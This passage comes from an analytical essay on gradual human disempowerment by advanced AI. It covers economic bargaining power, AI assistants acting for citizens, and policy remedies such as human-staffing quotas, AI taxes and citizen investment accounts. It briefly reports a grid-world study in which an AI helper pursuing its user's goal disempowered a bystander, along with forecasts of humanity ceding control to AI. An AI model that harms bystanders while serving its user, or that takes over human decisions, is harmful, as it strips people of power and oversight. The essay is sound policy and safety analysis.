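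But Davidson accepts much of the argument as it applies to everyone else. Once people's work has no economic value, states have less incentive to serve them, and power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. Anyone outside that group would have lost most of their bargaining power, whether a few people or no people were in control. That difference matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future, but much less to someone whose benefits the government has just cut.

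### AI that speaks for people

Handing decisions to AI might also be an improvement. Davidson describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AI that is wiser and reliably on our side. Collins (2026) makes a more modest case in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. Research since the 1950s has shown that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some fields, and Collins wants to use those benefits but fears that competition could eventually push people out of decisions altogether.

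AI could make it much easier for people to voice objections. Someone who stands to lose $200 from a new fee probably won't spend 20 hours fighting it, but might let an AI assistant read the law, find others in the same position and draft a joint complaint. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their remedies, and Duvenaud calls AI that is truly on people's side the biggest reason for hope.

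Duvenaud gives two reasons why it might not be enough. First, good advice doesn't make people cooperate. Everyone may see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Second, a government has little reason to let citizens use AI that could organise an effective protest against it. Officials might keep systems that do whatever they ask and give the public restricted versions.

An assistant that serves one person faithfully can harm someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI helper, its user and a bystander in small grid worlds, and found that the bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of the settings generated. When the helper could intervene directly, the figure was 96 per cent when it inferred and pursued the user's goal, and 27 per cent when it tried to widen the user's options. A grid world can't show how often this would happen in politics, but the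 result is a reason not to assume that giving every citizen a loyal assistant would protect them all.

### Would there be time to respond?

Davidson thinks much of the work on this problem can wait. A coup may leave no time to react, but a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study it, with increasingly capable AI to help them. This is a reasonable argument for not settling every detail now, but a weaker one for waiting to act, because people would be losing the means to act during those years.

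Duvenaud expects slow and sudden losses to combine. Citizens' ties to the army and the government might weaken over several years, after which a coup would meet less resistance. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that once AI allocates public resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive. Institutions remove it to save money, and then nobody can contest the results. This is a mechanism to watch for rather than a finding, because Sahoo is describing a possible world around 2049.

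The argument also depends on a demanding condition, that AI masters every essential job. If it never masters some of them, the people who do those jobs keep their leverage. In the paper's wage projection, that leverage would be greatest shortly before it disappeared. A few thousand electricians whom no machine could replace might halt an automated economy by striking, but they would have no particular duty to strike for anyone else, and employers would have a strong reason to automate their work next.

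### Evidence and forecast

Some parts of the argument rest on past events. Governments have yielded to people they needed, as in East Germany, and companies have changed public policy for profit. There is less evidence about what happens to people who become dependent. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that people who leave work by choice may fare much better than those forced out, even when their material circumstances are the same. It also uses the examples of financially dependent spouses and the Gulf states to suggest that dependence can erode people's ability to leave a bad arrangement. These comparisons are useful, but neither a marriage nor an oil state closely resembles a country where machines do nearly all the work.

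Research on individual users bears only indirectly on gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues, who studied Claude conversations, suggest that more of the economy could drift away from what people want if teams of people and AI outcompeted purely human teams but produced work that no longer reflected the people's values. The study did not test whether this is happening.

The rest is forecast, since nobody has observed AI replacing almost all human work, wages collapsing as a result, or an established democracy turning away from citizens it no longer needed. Expert judgments vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to highly capable AI in a way that leads to extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline unless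 something more dramatic goes wrong first, because people will hand over power voluntarily. Davidson considers it a useful way to think about other risks but doubts that it is an important separate risk.

Better measurement could narrow this disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. A fall in labour's share would fit their argument but not prove it, because profits can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

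### Keeping reversal possible

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and laws that people can understand without help from AI. But they expect most restrictions to be stopgaps, because the more a restriction costs, the more companies gain by evading it. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

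A rule can preserve a country's ability to stop using AI without banning it. Suppose the government required each of the ten insurers to handle 5 per cent of its claims with human staff. The average cost would rise from $30 to $31 a claim, so a foreign rival could undercut them by $1, instead of $20 under a full ban. The country would keep trained people and working procedures that a later government could expand. A rule like this is cheap enough to survive competition, and it makes most sense for services that people can't do without.

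It would not give a government any reason to use the fallback, so people also need some leverage of their own. Davidson's most interesting proposal might provide it. The state would tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At 4 per cent, $300,000 would yield $12,000 a year, the same as the payment in the earlier example. A government can cut a benefit in its next budget, but it would have to confiscate property to take the investment away. If people could also move their money abroad, they would regain a form of exit that the government would notice.

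The difficulty is the cost. Giving $300,000 to each of 10 million adults would take $3 trillion, or 15 years of that government's entire revenue, so the government would have to start early with small sums and let them grow. Even then, ownership protects people only as long as courts enforce it.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the tokens that AI models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would do little to keep people in work. A 50 per cent tax would raise the cost of the insurers' AI-handled claims from $30 to $45, still less than the $50 for human staff. And if the proceeds went into the general budget, the government would become more dependent on AI companies, the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. Paying the proceeds directly into people's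 investment accounts would avoid some of that dependence.

The case for acting early is stronger than the case for any single tax. Clark and the Golders explain that people with bargaining power have demanded constitutions and parliaments, instead of accepting a ruler's promises, because they knew the ruler might need them less in future and wanted limits that would still hold then. Most people still have work to withhold and taxes to pay, so they are better placed to demand such limits now than they would be after automation. Limits on automating the police and the army seem especially important, because a government with machines to enforce its orders could ignore election results and courts.

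The army is also where a country takes the greatest risk by acting alone, since a rival might not keep its own soldiers. Davidson thinks an agreement may be feasible because so few countries lead in AI, and because AI could help them negotiate. But Davidson also describes how it could fail. A country would want its own AI to inspect a rival's training data and code to check that the rival was complying, and the rival would refuse for fear that the AI would pass on its secrets.
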